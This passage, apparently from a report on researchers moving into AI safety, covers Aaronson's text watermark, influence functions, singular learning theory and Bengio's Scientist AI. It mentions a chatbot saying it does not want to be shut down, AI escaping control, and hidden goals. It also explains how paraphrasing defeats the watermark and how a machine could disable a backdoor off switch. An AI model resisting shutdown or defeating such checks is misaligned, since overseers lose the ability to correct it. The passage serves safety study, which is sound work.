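Aaronson had changed his mind because systems such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to experiment on, and because his former student Paul Christiano, who had gone into AI safety before him, had helped lay the foundations of a mathematical theory. When a reader suggested that at 41 he was too old to learn AI, Aaronson answered that he would be doing the same kind of theory as before, "just applied to a new domain".

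OpenAI's staff hoped he could apply results about interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a weak but honest checker questions a far more powerful, untrustworthy machine until the checker can tell whether a claim is true. People may one day have to check AI systems' work in much the same way. But the theorems cover only claims that can be stated mathematically, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice to humans" that way.

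In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson lists what he wanted from a project after five months at OpenAI. The company had to be able to use it in current systems, it had to address a real safety worry, and it had to be something theoretical computer science could help with. He had feared that no project would meet all three conditions, but he found a few that did. His main one was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would show whether a piece of text came from OpenAI's model.

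### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, p, and a computer normally picks one at random in those proportions. Aaronson kept the probabilities and replaced the random draw. For each candidate, a function with a secret key takes the last few tokens together with the candidate and returns a number, r, between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. Filan (2023), who interviewed Aaronson for a podcast on AI safety, drew out the rule, which is to choose the token with the largest value of

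r^(1/p)

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the function gives them 0.5 and 0.7. Their scores are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the model writes the second, less likely token.

Over many choices, each token still appears exactly as often as it should. If r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) falls below some value x is x^p. The probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1, so the chance that token i comes out on top is

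∫₀¹ pᵢ x^(pᵢ − 1) × x^(1 − pᵢ) dx = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dx = pᵢ

The watermark therefore doesn't make the writing worse. Aaronson says this surprised people, because the obvious way to mark text is to favour certain words, which changes their probabilities.

Someone with the key can test a text without the original prompt by recalculating r for every token and adding up ln(1/(1 − r)). In ordinary text, each token adds 1 on average. Tokens in watermarked text add more because they tend to have high values of r. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, the average is 1.5, so a passage with 200 such choices would score about 300, compared with about 200 without the watermark. The standard deviation for unmarked text is about 14, so a score of 300 would be about seven standard deviations above the unmarked average, too high to be a plausible accident.

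The signal is weaker when the model has little choice. If someone asks for the first 200 prime numbers, almost every token is certain, and a certain token adds only 1 on average with or without the watermark. If only one token in ten in the earlier passage offered an even choice, the expected score would be 210, which proves nothing. It would take 20,000 tokens to get a signal as clear as before. This fits a theorem that Aaronson proved. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

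(1/δ²) × log(1/α)

where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how much choice the model has, and α is the acceptable chance of error. A tenth of the entropy requires 100 times as much text. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and in practice a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

### Editing, paraphrase and deployment

The watermark can survive light editing. The version Aaronson described to Filan used sequences of five tokens. If a student changes every twentieth token in the 200-token passage, each change affects five sequences, so a quarter of the sequences lose the signal. The expected score falls from 300 to 275, which is still more than five standard deviations above normal. Reordering whole paragraphs does even less damage because most sequences stay intact.

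Paraphrasing removes the signal almost completely. A student can ask a second AI model to reword the essay, or ask for it in French and run it through a translation program. Hardly any of the original sequences remain, so the score returns to about 200. Aaronson said he did not know how to prevent this. A watermark in the ideas might survive translation, but it could force the model to write in one recognisable way. *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?*, a forum post, argues that making a watermark more robust also makes it much less efficient, so a detector needs more text.

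After seven or eight months at OpenAI, Aaronson told Filan that people sometimes asked whether he had solved alignment yet. He wanted to reply that he could spend "five or ten years just on this watermarking problem" without fully solving it.

OpenAI never used the watermark in its products, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind has used a very similar method in its Gemini models as part of its SynthID system. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) reported that Google had published its method the previous October. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson complained in late 2025 that people had to apply to use Google's detector and rarely got access. The detector is therefore of little use to teachers who suspect cheating.

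Research on watermarks has continued with Aaronson in a less central role. He gave an invited talk at a 2025 workshop on the subject at ICLR, a machine learning conference, according to ICLR's *Scott Aaronson* (2025). He credits younger theorists, including his former undergraduate Sam Gunn, with insights well beyond his own. Deployment may now depend more on politics than on mathematics. In February 2026, his blog linked to an article calling for a law requiring companies to watermark the output of language models.

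### Aaronson's group in Austin

The leave changed Aaronson's work when he returned. In *Openness on OpenAI* (2024), he called his 15 years of mostly avoiding AI safety a huge mistake. He planned to redirect at least part of his academic work to problems where AI safety overlaps with theoretical computer science, without giving up quantum computing. He was open to further leave at AI organisations but expected to remain an academic, because he never wanted to have to speak for a company or censor himself.

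In 2025 Aaronson received a grant to build a group in Austin. Good Ventures records it as $1,650,000 over three years, or $550,000 a year, almost nine times the average yearly award in the 2015 round of safety grants. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he wrote that two doctoral students and several undergraduates were already working in this area. He had also applied for grants in quantum computing but worried about the future of the National Science Foundation. Because only the safety funding is secure, the group could shift further toward safety than he intended.

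Two of the group's interests show how a theorist can approach questions that usually call for experiments. In 2022, cryptographers led by Shafi Goldwasser found a way to hide a backdoor in certain simple neural networks, so that a secret input triggers behaviour chosen by the trainer. Finding the backdoor would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe is practically impossible. Some people saw this as bad news for interpretability research. Aaronson suggested using it as an off switch, with a secret instruction that shuts the system down. The system could not find the instruction in its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

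Russell's approach to shutdown gives a machine a reason to keep its off switch, while Aaronson's hides the switch in a backdoor, since the machine may try to remove it. Aaronson points out that a machine could defeat the backdoor without finding it, either by adding a program that blocks any output resembling a shutdown or by training a second machine without the backdoor. Other researchers have also found technical problems in the 2022 work.

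The group's other project concerns interpretability. Christiano asked whether there is always a short, checkable explanation when a neural network never gives a certain kind of output. He wanted to compare such a network with a random one. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out which random networks make the comparison meaningful. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With enough layers, a random network of this kind gives nearly the same output for every input, so it is a poor comparison. Subtracting ReLU's average value, about 0.4, solves the problem. Researchers can now ask Christiano's question properly. Aaronson suspects the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

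In the same talk, given to the UK AI Security Institute in October 2025, Aaronson said he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment. He had a collection of separate problems where theory had helped or might help.

### Roger Grosse and influence functions

Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, came from second-order optimisation, a way of training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, the measure of the model's error. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes. But a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a full table of their curvature would be impractically large, with a trillion entries. In 2015 James Martens and Grosse published an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces this table with two tables of a million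 entries each.

The same approximation turned out to be useful for a safety question. When a chatbot says that it does not want to be shut down, researchers would like to know whether it is copying a science fiction story or drawing on something more general. An influence function estimates how the answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

influence = −(slope of answer) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (slope of document's loss)

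Suppose a model has one weight, the loss on a training document has a slope of −3, and the curvature is 2. Each unit of importance added to the document then moves the weight up by 3/2 = 1.5 units. If the answer's score rises by 0.4 for each unit of weight, the document's influence is 0.6. If the curvature were 6, the rest of the training data would constrain the weight more, and the influence would be only 0.2. A real language model has billions of weights, so researchers can't calculate the inverse of the curvature exactly and need an approximation like K-FAC.

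In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues worked with researchers at Anthropic to apply a refined version of influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential documents for small models often just shared words with the answer, while those for larger models were more likely to share its ideas. This suggests that larger models do more than repeat passages they have seen.

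However, a document's influence fell almost to zero when the team reversed the order of its key phrases, which would be odd if the model had learned the underlying idea. The method also estimates only the effect of a small change near the finished model, not what would have happened if developers had removed a whole category of documents and retrained the model.

Researchers are still improving the approximation. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, including Grosse, found that a more accurate estimate of the curvature term made it easier to identify which training data mattered. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), by Kreer and colleagues, avoids inverting the curvature by sampling many slightly different versions of the model, a technique that Murfet's colleagues at Timaeus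 also use.

### Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet worked on algebraic geometry, logic and mathematical physics at the University of Melbourne before turning to statistical learning theory, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations, including their singularities, which are points where a shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip.

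Such shapes matter for neural networks because many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. The best settings form a complicated shape with singularities, while textbook statistics usually assumes a single best point. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with this. Its central formula gives the free energy of a region of possible weights, which is lower when the region explains the data better:

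F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The term λ log n penalizes complex solutions. In a textbook model, λ is half the number of weights, but it can be much lower in a neural network because many changes to the weights don't affect behaviour.

A lower λ means more nearby settings work almost equally well. If the loss is w², where w is a single weight, the values of w with a loss below 0.0001 lie within 0.01 of the best value, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they lie within 0.1, a range ten times as wide, and λ is 1/4.

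The formula implies that the best kind of solution can change abruptly as the data grow. This invented example compares a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one:

| Training examples | Free energy of simple solution (L = 0.2, λ = 10) | Free energy of complex solution (L = 0.1, λ = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 269 | 514 |
| 10,000 | 2,092 | 1,553 |

With 1,000 examples the simple solution is better, because the complexity penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so the more accurate solution becomes better at a little over 4,000. Physicists call this kind of switch a phase transition, like water turning to ice.

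Murfet's group uses the idea to detect when a model's internal structure changes during training. Researchers save copies of the model during training and estimate λ for each copy by checking how quickly the loss rises when they change the weights slightly. A sharp change in λ suggests that the model has started to solve its task in a new way, even if the loss is falling smoothly. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues used this method to divide the training of small models into stages. One language model learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

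The method might eventually improve safety by warning developers when a model acquires a dangerous ability or goal, but that is still a long way off. A change in λ shows that the model has changed, but not what it has learned or whether that is harmful. The theory also describes an idealised form of learning that takes every possible setting of the weights into account, whereas real training follows a single path through them. Nobody yet knows how well the estimates would work as a warning in the largest models.

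Murfet had his tools before the safety organisation Timaeus existed. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, Murfet supervised a master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks in 2021. The founders of Timaeus began planning it in June 2023, and presented the theory as a bridge that could bring mathematicians, physicists and biologists into alignment research. Murfet gave up his post in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

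In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined to form a non-profit, Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that its founders thought companies' experimental methods could not show in advance that superintelligent AI would be safe, and that they planned to pursue several theories at once. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its first funding consists of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Singular learning theory has gone from one mathematician's research topic to part of a large programme in about five years.

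### Does the tool choose the problem?

Aaronson's case is the best evidence that professors save time by keeping their methods. He had a theorem and a working prototype within five months of joining OpenAI, although he called himself a newcomer to the subject. A professor who stays close to earlier work should also avoid much of the pivot penalty. One who can already judge a proof or an approximation in the field is less likely to mistake a weak result for a strong one.

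But professors who start from a method may choose problems because they suit the method. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this complaint about the whole field in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared the field to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A commenter on Aaronson's blog worried that theorists were shaping their research so that it "LOOKS important" next to the successes of engineers, and asked why proofs would help AI safety more than what engineers already do.

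Aaronson replied that theorists had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth finding out whether they could do something similar for alignment. He also said that he had never been much of a software engineer, and that without theory his main contribution would probably be moral philosophy or political advocacy. He was therefore not giving up better experimental work to do theory, but a funder could spend the same money on an experimenter.

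Aaronson has argued that researchers need either data or a clear mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), he advised people to start with problems they could make progress on, even if other problems worried them more. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave him another argument for theory. In most engineering, trying something and seeing that it works is enough, but a method that works on today's AI might fail on a much more capable system, when it matters most.

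These are good reasons to have theorists in the field, but weaker reasons to work on any particular problem. When Aaronson joined OpenAI, the company hoped he would help with checking powerful AI, and watermarking was not among the three projects he listed. It was a problem he could solve, but some colleagues told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not about students cheating on essays. He answered that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether anyone can reliably mark an AI's output as its own. It does, but his method does not yet answer that question, because paraphrasing the output defeats the watermark.

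The criticism seems less fair to Russell. His training let him see a fault in his own subject, which had usually assumed that designers could give a machine the right goal. The off-switch game is simple enough to solve on paper, but the problem behind it would matter even if nobody had the mathematics to study it. The criticism is partly fair to Grosse. Researchers have good reasons to ask where a model's behaviour comes from, but his approximation makes some versions of that question much easier to study than others.

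One test of a method is whether people with no attachment to it choose to use it. Watermarking does well on this test, since Google uses a scheme much like Aaronson's. Anthropic's researchers put their own time and computing into influence functions. Singular learning theory has attracted alignment researchers from a government institute, which is encouraging, though they joined a project to develop the theory further. The off-switch game has shaped how researchers think about shutdown, but there is little sign that developers use its solution in their products.

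Large grants are a weaker test because the two grants here reflect one organisation's judgment that theory deserves support. Coefficient Giving funds Aaronson's group and is so far Resolution's only funder.

Researchers can reduce the risk of choosing problems to fit their tools by letting other people supply the problems. Aaronson wants his group to act as a "consulting shop" to which alignment researchers can bring questions. Resolution plans to combine methods. For example, learning theory might help identify what developers can adjust during training, while other techniques determine how much to adjust it. Under both plans, someone still needs to notice important problems that none of the available tools can solve.

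Many professors may never find a problem that fits their methods, and the well-known cases leave them out. The University of Sydney held a programme on the mathematics of AI safety in late 2025, which Murfet helped to organise, because many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to do so. Professors in this position could still start with the danger and develop new methods to address it, as Yoshua Bengio has tried to do, but they would have to give up more of what they already know.

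## Yoshua Bengio's new agenda

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that made deep learning possible. He is the best-documented case of a leading researcher turning to AI safety. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), he wrote that he had "completely reoriented" his research toward making AI safe by design. Nearly everything known about his reasons comes from Bengio himself, but readers can check his papers to see how much of his research changed.

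### What kept him from the question

Bengio began research in 1986, hoping that a few simple principles could explain intelligence, much as the laws of physics explain the physical world. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that he used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing methods, which made it hard to design safeguards in advance.

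Bengio helped produce a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and later led an international working group on the subject. But he believed that some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, would be enough to address AI's effects on society.

Bengio also knew the argument for catastrophic risk well before he acted on it. He read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication and understood the reasoning, but says he had not taken in what it meant for his own career. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an essay addressed to researchers he had trained, he blames motivated reasoning. He wanted to keep doing work he loved, so he told himself that the danger was remote and that other people would fix it in time.

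Bengio's explanation is plausible, but he gives it in hindsight. Many researchers in 2019 expected human-level AI to take decades, and someone with no emotional stake in the answer could have agreed with them.

### What changed in 2023

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 reasoned even better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing, training and data.

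Bengio's own research added to his worry. For more than two years he had been working on a way to train large networks that might give them "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. If those abilities were the main thing missing, human-level AI could be close. He replaced his old estimate of when it would arrive with 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence, or 2028 to 2043 counting from 2023.

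Bengio also had a grandson who was about a year old. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, an interview with Pomeroy and Whiting, he recalled wondering whether the boy would have a life, or live in a democracy, at 21. He felt he could not continue his usual research. The new forecast and his concern for his family probably reinforced each other, because a danger centuries away would not have threatened anyone he knew.

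Bengio's accounts of when his view changed differ slightly. In 2025 he wrote that it changed completely in January 2023, but his 2023 essay describes concern that grew over the winter and spring. The essay is probably more reliable, since he wrote it within months of the events.

The break-even model predicts that professors will switch only if they think research can still reduce the danger. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that at first he felt "desperate" and had no idea how to solve the problem. He first responded by warning the public, including by signing a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. According to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, he began work on what became his non-profit, LawZero, in spring 2024.

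### How Scientist AI would work

AI companies increasingly build agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals, and ways to act on the world. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

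The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what caused the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The weight of each theory is proportional to

2^(−length) × P(data | theory)

where length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a complicated theory has to explain the data much better than a simple one to compete with it. To answer a question, the system averages over the theories:

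P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory, data) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete an old folder from a hospital's server. One theory is that the folder is a spare copy, and another is that it holds the only copy of some patients' records. The second theory takes three more bits to describe, so it starts with an eighth of the weight of the first. The log shows that someone opened the folder last week, which had a 10% chance of happening if the folder is a spare copy and a 20% chance if it holds the only copy. The weights are then 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 for the first theory and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for the second.

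If deleting a spare copy has a 1% chance of causing serious harm and deleting the only copy has a 50% chance, the overall estimate is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108

or about 11%. A hospital that set its limit at 5% would have the system block the deletion. A system that relied on the likeliest theory alone would have estimated 1% and let the agent proceed.

The system also has to distinguish what is true from what people say. A language model learns to imitate text, including text by people who are lying or mistaken. If an administrator's email called the folder a spare copy, Scientist AI would treat the email as evidence that the administrator wrote those words. The administrator may have written them because the folder really is a spare copy, or out of carelessness.

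*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal version. Its main rule is consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. Chatbot developers, by contrast, reward answers that people like, which can encourage sycophancy. The 2026 version also compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. If leaving the folder alone has a 1% chance of causing harm, deleting it multiplies the odds of harm by about 12.

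### The cost of considering every theory

The example has two theories, but a real question has far too many for any computer to add up, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the sum. Most of the computing would happen during training, and more computing should make the answers more accurate.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far used these methods only on short theories in specialised subjects. The network could also miss an important theory. For example, if it missed the possibility that the folder held the only copy of the records, it would estimate a 1% risk and allow the deletion. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, which helps with known possibilities but not with new ones.

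The 2026 paper treats its accuracy results as limits that a system approaches with more data and computing. For a system still short of those limits, the paper relies on safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is too high. That is sensible if the system's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but a system that lacks the right theory can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

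### Whether a predictor stays free of goals

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. Suppose customers will empty a bank if a trusted AI predicts its collapse, but leave their money there otherwise. Either prediction would come true, so a system free to choose between them would decide whether the bank collapses. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. This removes the influence, but the answer may be wrong once people see it. In the 2026 design, separate code that people can inspect chooses between such predictions by stated criteria.

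A reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a forum post about the 2025 paper, objected that a powerful enough system would probably form theories about itself, and that mismatches between its world model and reality could work like persistent goals, even if it had no hidden aims. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post, also predicts that Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents.

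Bengio and colleagues first replied that hidden goals make a theory longer. Ten extra bits of instructions would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. This covers theories that contain a scheming agent, but the neural network that does the calculations could also develop goals of its own. The 2026 paper addresses that possibility with a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%.

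Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers. They think C is small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences. The argument depends mainly on this second claim. Someone who believes that goal-directed thinking helps a network predict well would expect training to favour it anyway, in which case C could be large. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which its written explanations would not reveal.

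People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to screen such requests, but say laws and treaties are also needed.

### Competition from agents

Companies want systems that do things, so a system that only answers questions may find few buyers. When Wiblin raised this in a podcast interview, Bengio said he could have explained his plan better. In the short term, he wants to use the predictor to improve the monitors that companies already use on their agents. In the longer term, he hopes to build agents that are internally inhibited from doing what people do not want.

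This makes the plan easier to sell but takes it beyond the safety argument, which covers the predictor but not agents built on top of it. It also makes the plan more expensive. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version.

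### How much of the research is new

Much of Scientist AI comes from Bengio's earlier work. The clearest example is the generative flow network, which his group introduced in 2021. It generates candidates with probability proportional to a score, while ordinary reward training tends to settle on whatever scores highest. In the hospital example, a flow network would propose both theories, but the spare-copy theory four times as often as the other. By 2022, researchers had used these networks to generate causal models, a task close to what the new world model has to do.

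| Part of Scientist AI | Where it comes from | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Generating many theories | Flow networks, from 2021 | Theories now cover human motives and possible harms |
| Explaining data by its causes | Bengio's work on causal learning, including a 2020 paper on separating causal mechanisms | A claim's truth becomes one possible cause of someone making it |
| Reasoning before answering | His "system 2" research, from the mid-2010s | The reasoning improves an estimate and does not lead to an action |
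| Answering questions without pursuing goals | Other people's work on AI "oracles", from at least 2012 | Training itself is meant to prevent goals |

Most of the tools were Bengio's own, but the safety problem and the idea of an AI that only answers questions came largely from others. Given the dates, the training method that alarmed him in 2023 was probably the flow network. If so, he moved into AI safety partly by finding a different use for the research that had worried him.

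His papers changed more in purpose than in technique. Before 2023, a typical question was how a network could learn causes or generate varied drug candidates. Since then he has published *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), a policy article, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a forerunner of the guardrail. His team had also developed a method, mentioned in the 2025 paper, that uses flow networks to find prompts that make a model misbehave. These are selected examples, and there appears to be no full count of his papers by topic.

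"Completely" therefore describes his aims better than his methods. Bengio makes a similar distinction in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He describes a "big pivot" away from making AI more intelligent and from applying it to fields such as medicine, but says his view of what intelligence is has not reversed. By Hill and colleagues' measure, his technical safety papers might count as only moderate pivots, because they still cite many of the same machine learning conferences.

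### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reported that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The funding was more than five times the founding grant for Russell's centre, but much less than the cost of training one leading model.

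The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025, and the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing power in July 2026. By then LawZero had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year. Patriquin reported that it was also seeking money from the Canadian government and had not settled on a final product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

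The results so far are mostly theoretical. The main one is the 2026 safety argument, which specifies what the training data must look like but gives no finished method for producing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and says LawZero's researchers have proposed experiments to test them. LawZero's staff have also studied whether a model could detect that it is being trained. They have not yet shown that a full Scientist AI can match leading models, or that it stays free of goals at that scale.

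Bengio nevertheless told Goldman in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He credited a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough, and admitted that few researchers who worry about catastrophe share his confidence. He leads LawZero, so he was predicting his own organisation's success, about six months before it published its formal argument. He says motivated reasoning once kept him from seeing the danger, and it could also lead him to overrate his own solution.

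Bengio is optimistic that a technical solution exists, but he still doubts that companies will behave safely without one. In October 2026 he urged researchers who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies.

### His university group and the safety report

Bengio has kept his professorship. *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists him as both a full professor and LawZero's scientific director. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, and has its offices there. Hugo Larochelle now holds Bengio's former post as Mila's scientific director, according to Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025*.

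There is little public information about how many of his students finished theses on older topics, moved to safety or found another supervisor. Author lists give a rough idea of who does the new work. The 2025 paper has 13 authors, 12 of whom gave Mila as an affiliation, and the announcement on the Alignment Forum, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, credits a team called Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity. The 2026 paper has 16 authors, 10 of whom belonged to LawZero, but only Bengio and Oliver Richardson also listed the Université de Montréal.

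Bengio appears to have changed direction mainly by building a new team, rather than waiting for his university group to turn over. Building that team took fame and tens of millions of dollars, so an associate professor with one grant could not easily do the same.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and the available safeguards. More than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations contributed to the 2026 edition, according to his website. The work keeps him in touch with the whole field, but it involves reviewing other people's evidence and takes time he could spend on Scientist AI. He does not seem to have said how he divides his time between the two. At LawZero he is co-president with Sam Ramadori, a former chief executive who runs the organisation and raises money, which presumably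 leaves Bengio more time for research and the report.

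## Leave, double posts and departure from the university

Bengio could raise tens of millions of dollars and build LawZero alongside his university group. Most professors who want to work on AI safety have to choose among existing institutions. They can stay at the university, join an AI company or divide their time between the two. Mathematicians will soon have another option, an independent institute that plans to invite them for a semester.

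### What companies and universities offer

The main attraction of joining an AI company is access to its models. Outsiders can usually query a leading model only through a public service, with the company's safeguards switched on. Staff can study a model before its release, inspect its weights and train new versions of it. A professor on staff can test whether a certain kind of training makes the company's own model deceptive, working with engineers who know how to keep a large training run from failing. University groups can run similar experiments on smaller models or on models with public weights, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

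Even theorists now need more computing than they used to. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution, the non-profit that grew partly out of Timaeus, used AI agents to translate a result from algebraic geometry into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000 in model usage fees, about 70% of the average award in the 2015 round of safety grants, which had to last a whole project. A mathematician can still try out a safety problem with pen and paper, but using AI agents in this way requires a rich employer or a generous funder.

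Companies have begun to share some of these resources. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to a Simons Foundation programme for mathematicians, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). They also offered computing and model access to researchers the foundation supports. The programme covers mathematics and basic science, so it may not help someone working on safety.

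Companies also pay far more than universities, often partly in shares. That makes an offer easier to accept and the job harder to leave, and it gives researchers a financial interest in the success of a company whose products they are supposed to judge.

A university lets professors choose their own problems, so they can spend three years on a question that no product depends on or publish a result that embarrasses a company. It also gives them students, who may continue the work for decades after their supervisor stops.

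### Jacob Tsimerman's summer

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, chose a company but changed his mind within about six weeks. He had watched AI with growing concern for a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch, a safety researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley, published *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies ways AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity. Its scenarios include people using or misusing AI with fatal results and AI escaping human control.

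Tsimerman was also pursuing the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, which goes only to people under 40. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that two years earlier he had known he was close and had let himself "become obsessed". He won it on 23 July 2026, at age 38, for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, which concerns when a geometric shape can contain many points with special arithmetic properties. At a press conference that day, he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety.

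The medal may have worked somewhat like a tenure review, giving him a reason to stay with his old subject until a fixed date and much less reason afterwards. But before then he had already written the taxonomy and, as Cohen reported in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026), moved his attention away from number theory.

He also expected his old subject to lose its value. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said he was confident that AI would very soon become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same ceremony, disagreed and expected mathematicians to keep supplying new theories and ideas while AI handled technical details.

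Tsimerman's forecast changes the calculation in the earlier example, in which a tenured professor with 20 years left had to value safety work 1.25 times as much as the old topic to justify switching. If AI makes work on the old topic worthless after five years, staying produces only 5 useful units of research while switching still produces 16, so the professor should switch even if a unit of safety work is worth only a third as much. But an AI that can replace number theorists might also replace mathematicians who work on safety. If both kinds of work end after five years, the professor has to value safety work twice as much as the old topic. Pessimism about mathematics is therefore a good reason to switch only for someone who thinks human safety research will remain useful for longer than the old topic, or that the next few years of it matter far more than anything else they could do.

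Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, questioned whether Jacob Tsimerman was suited to the job, comparing his appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. Tsimerman had told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning laboratory.

### Why he changed course

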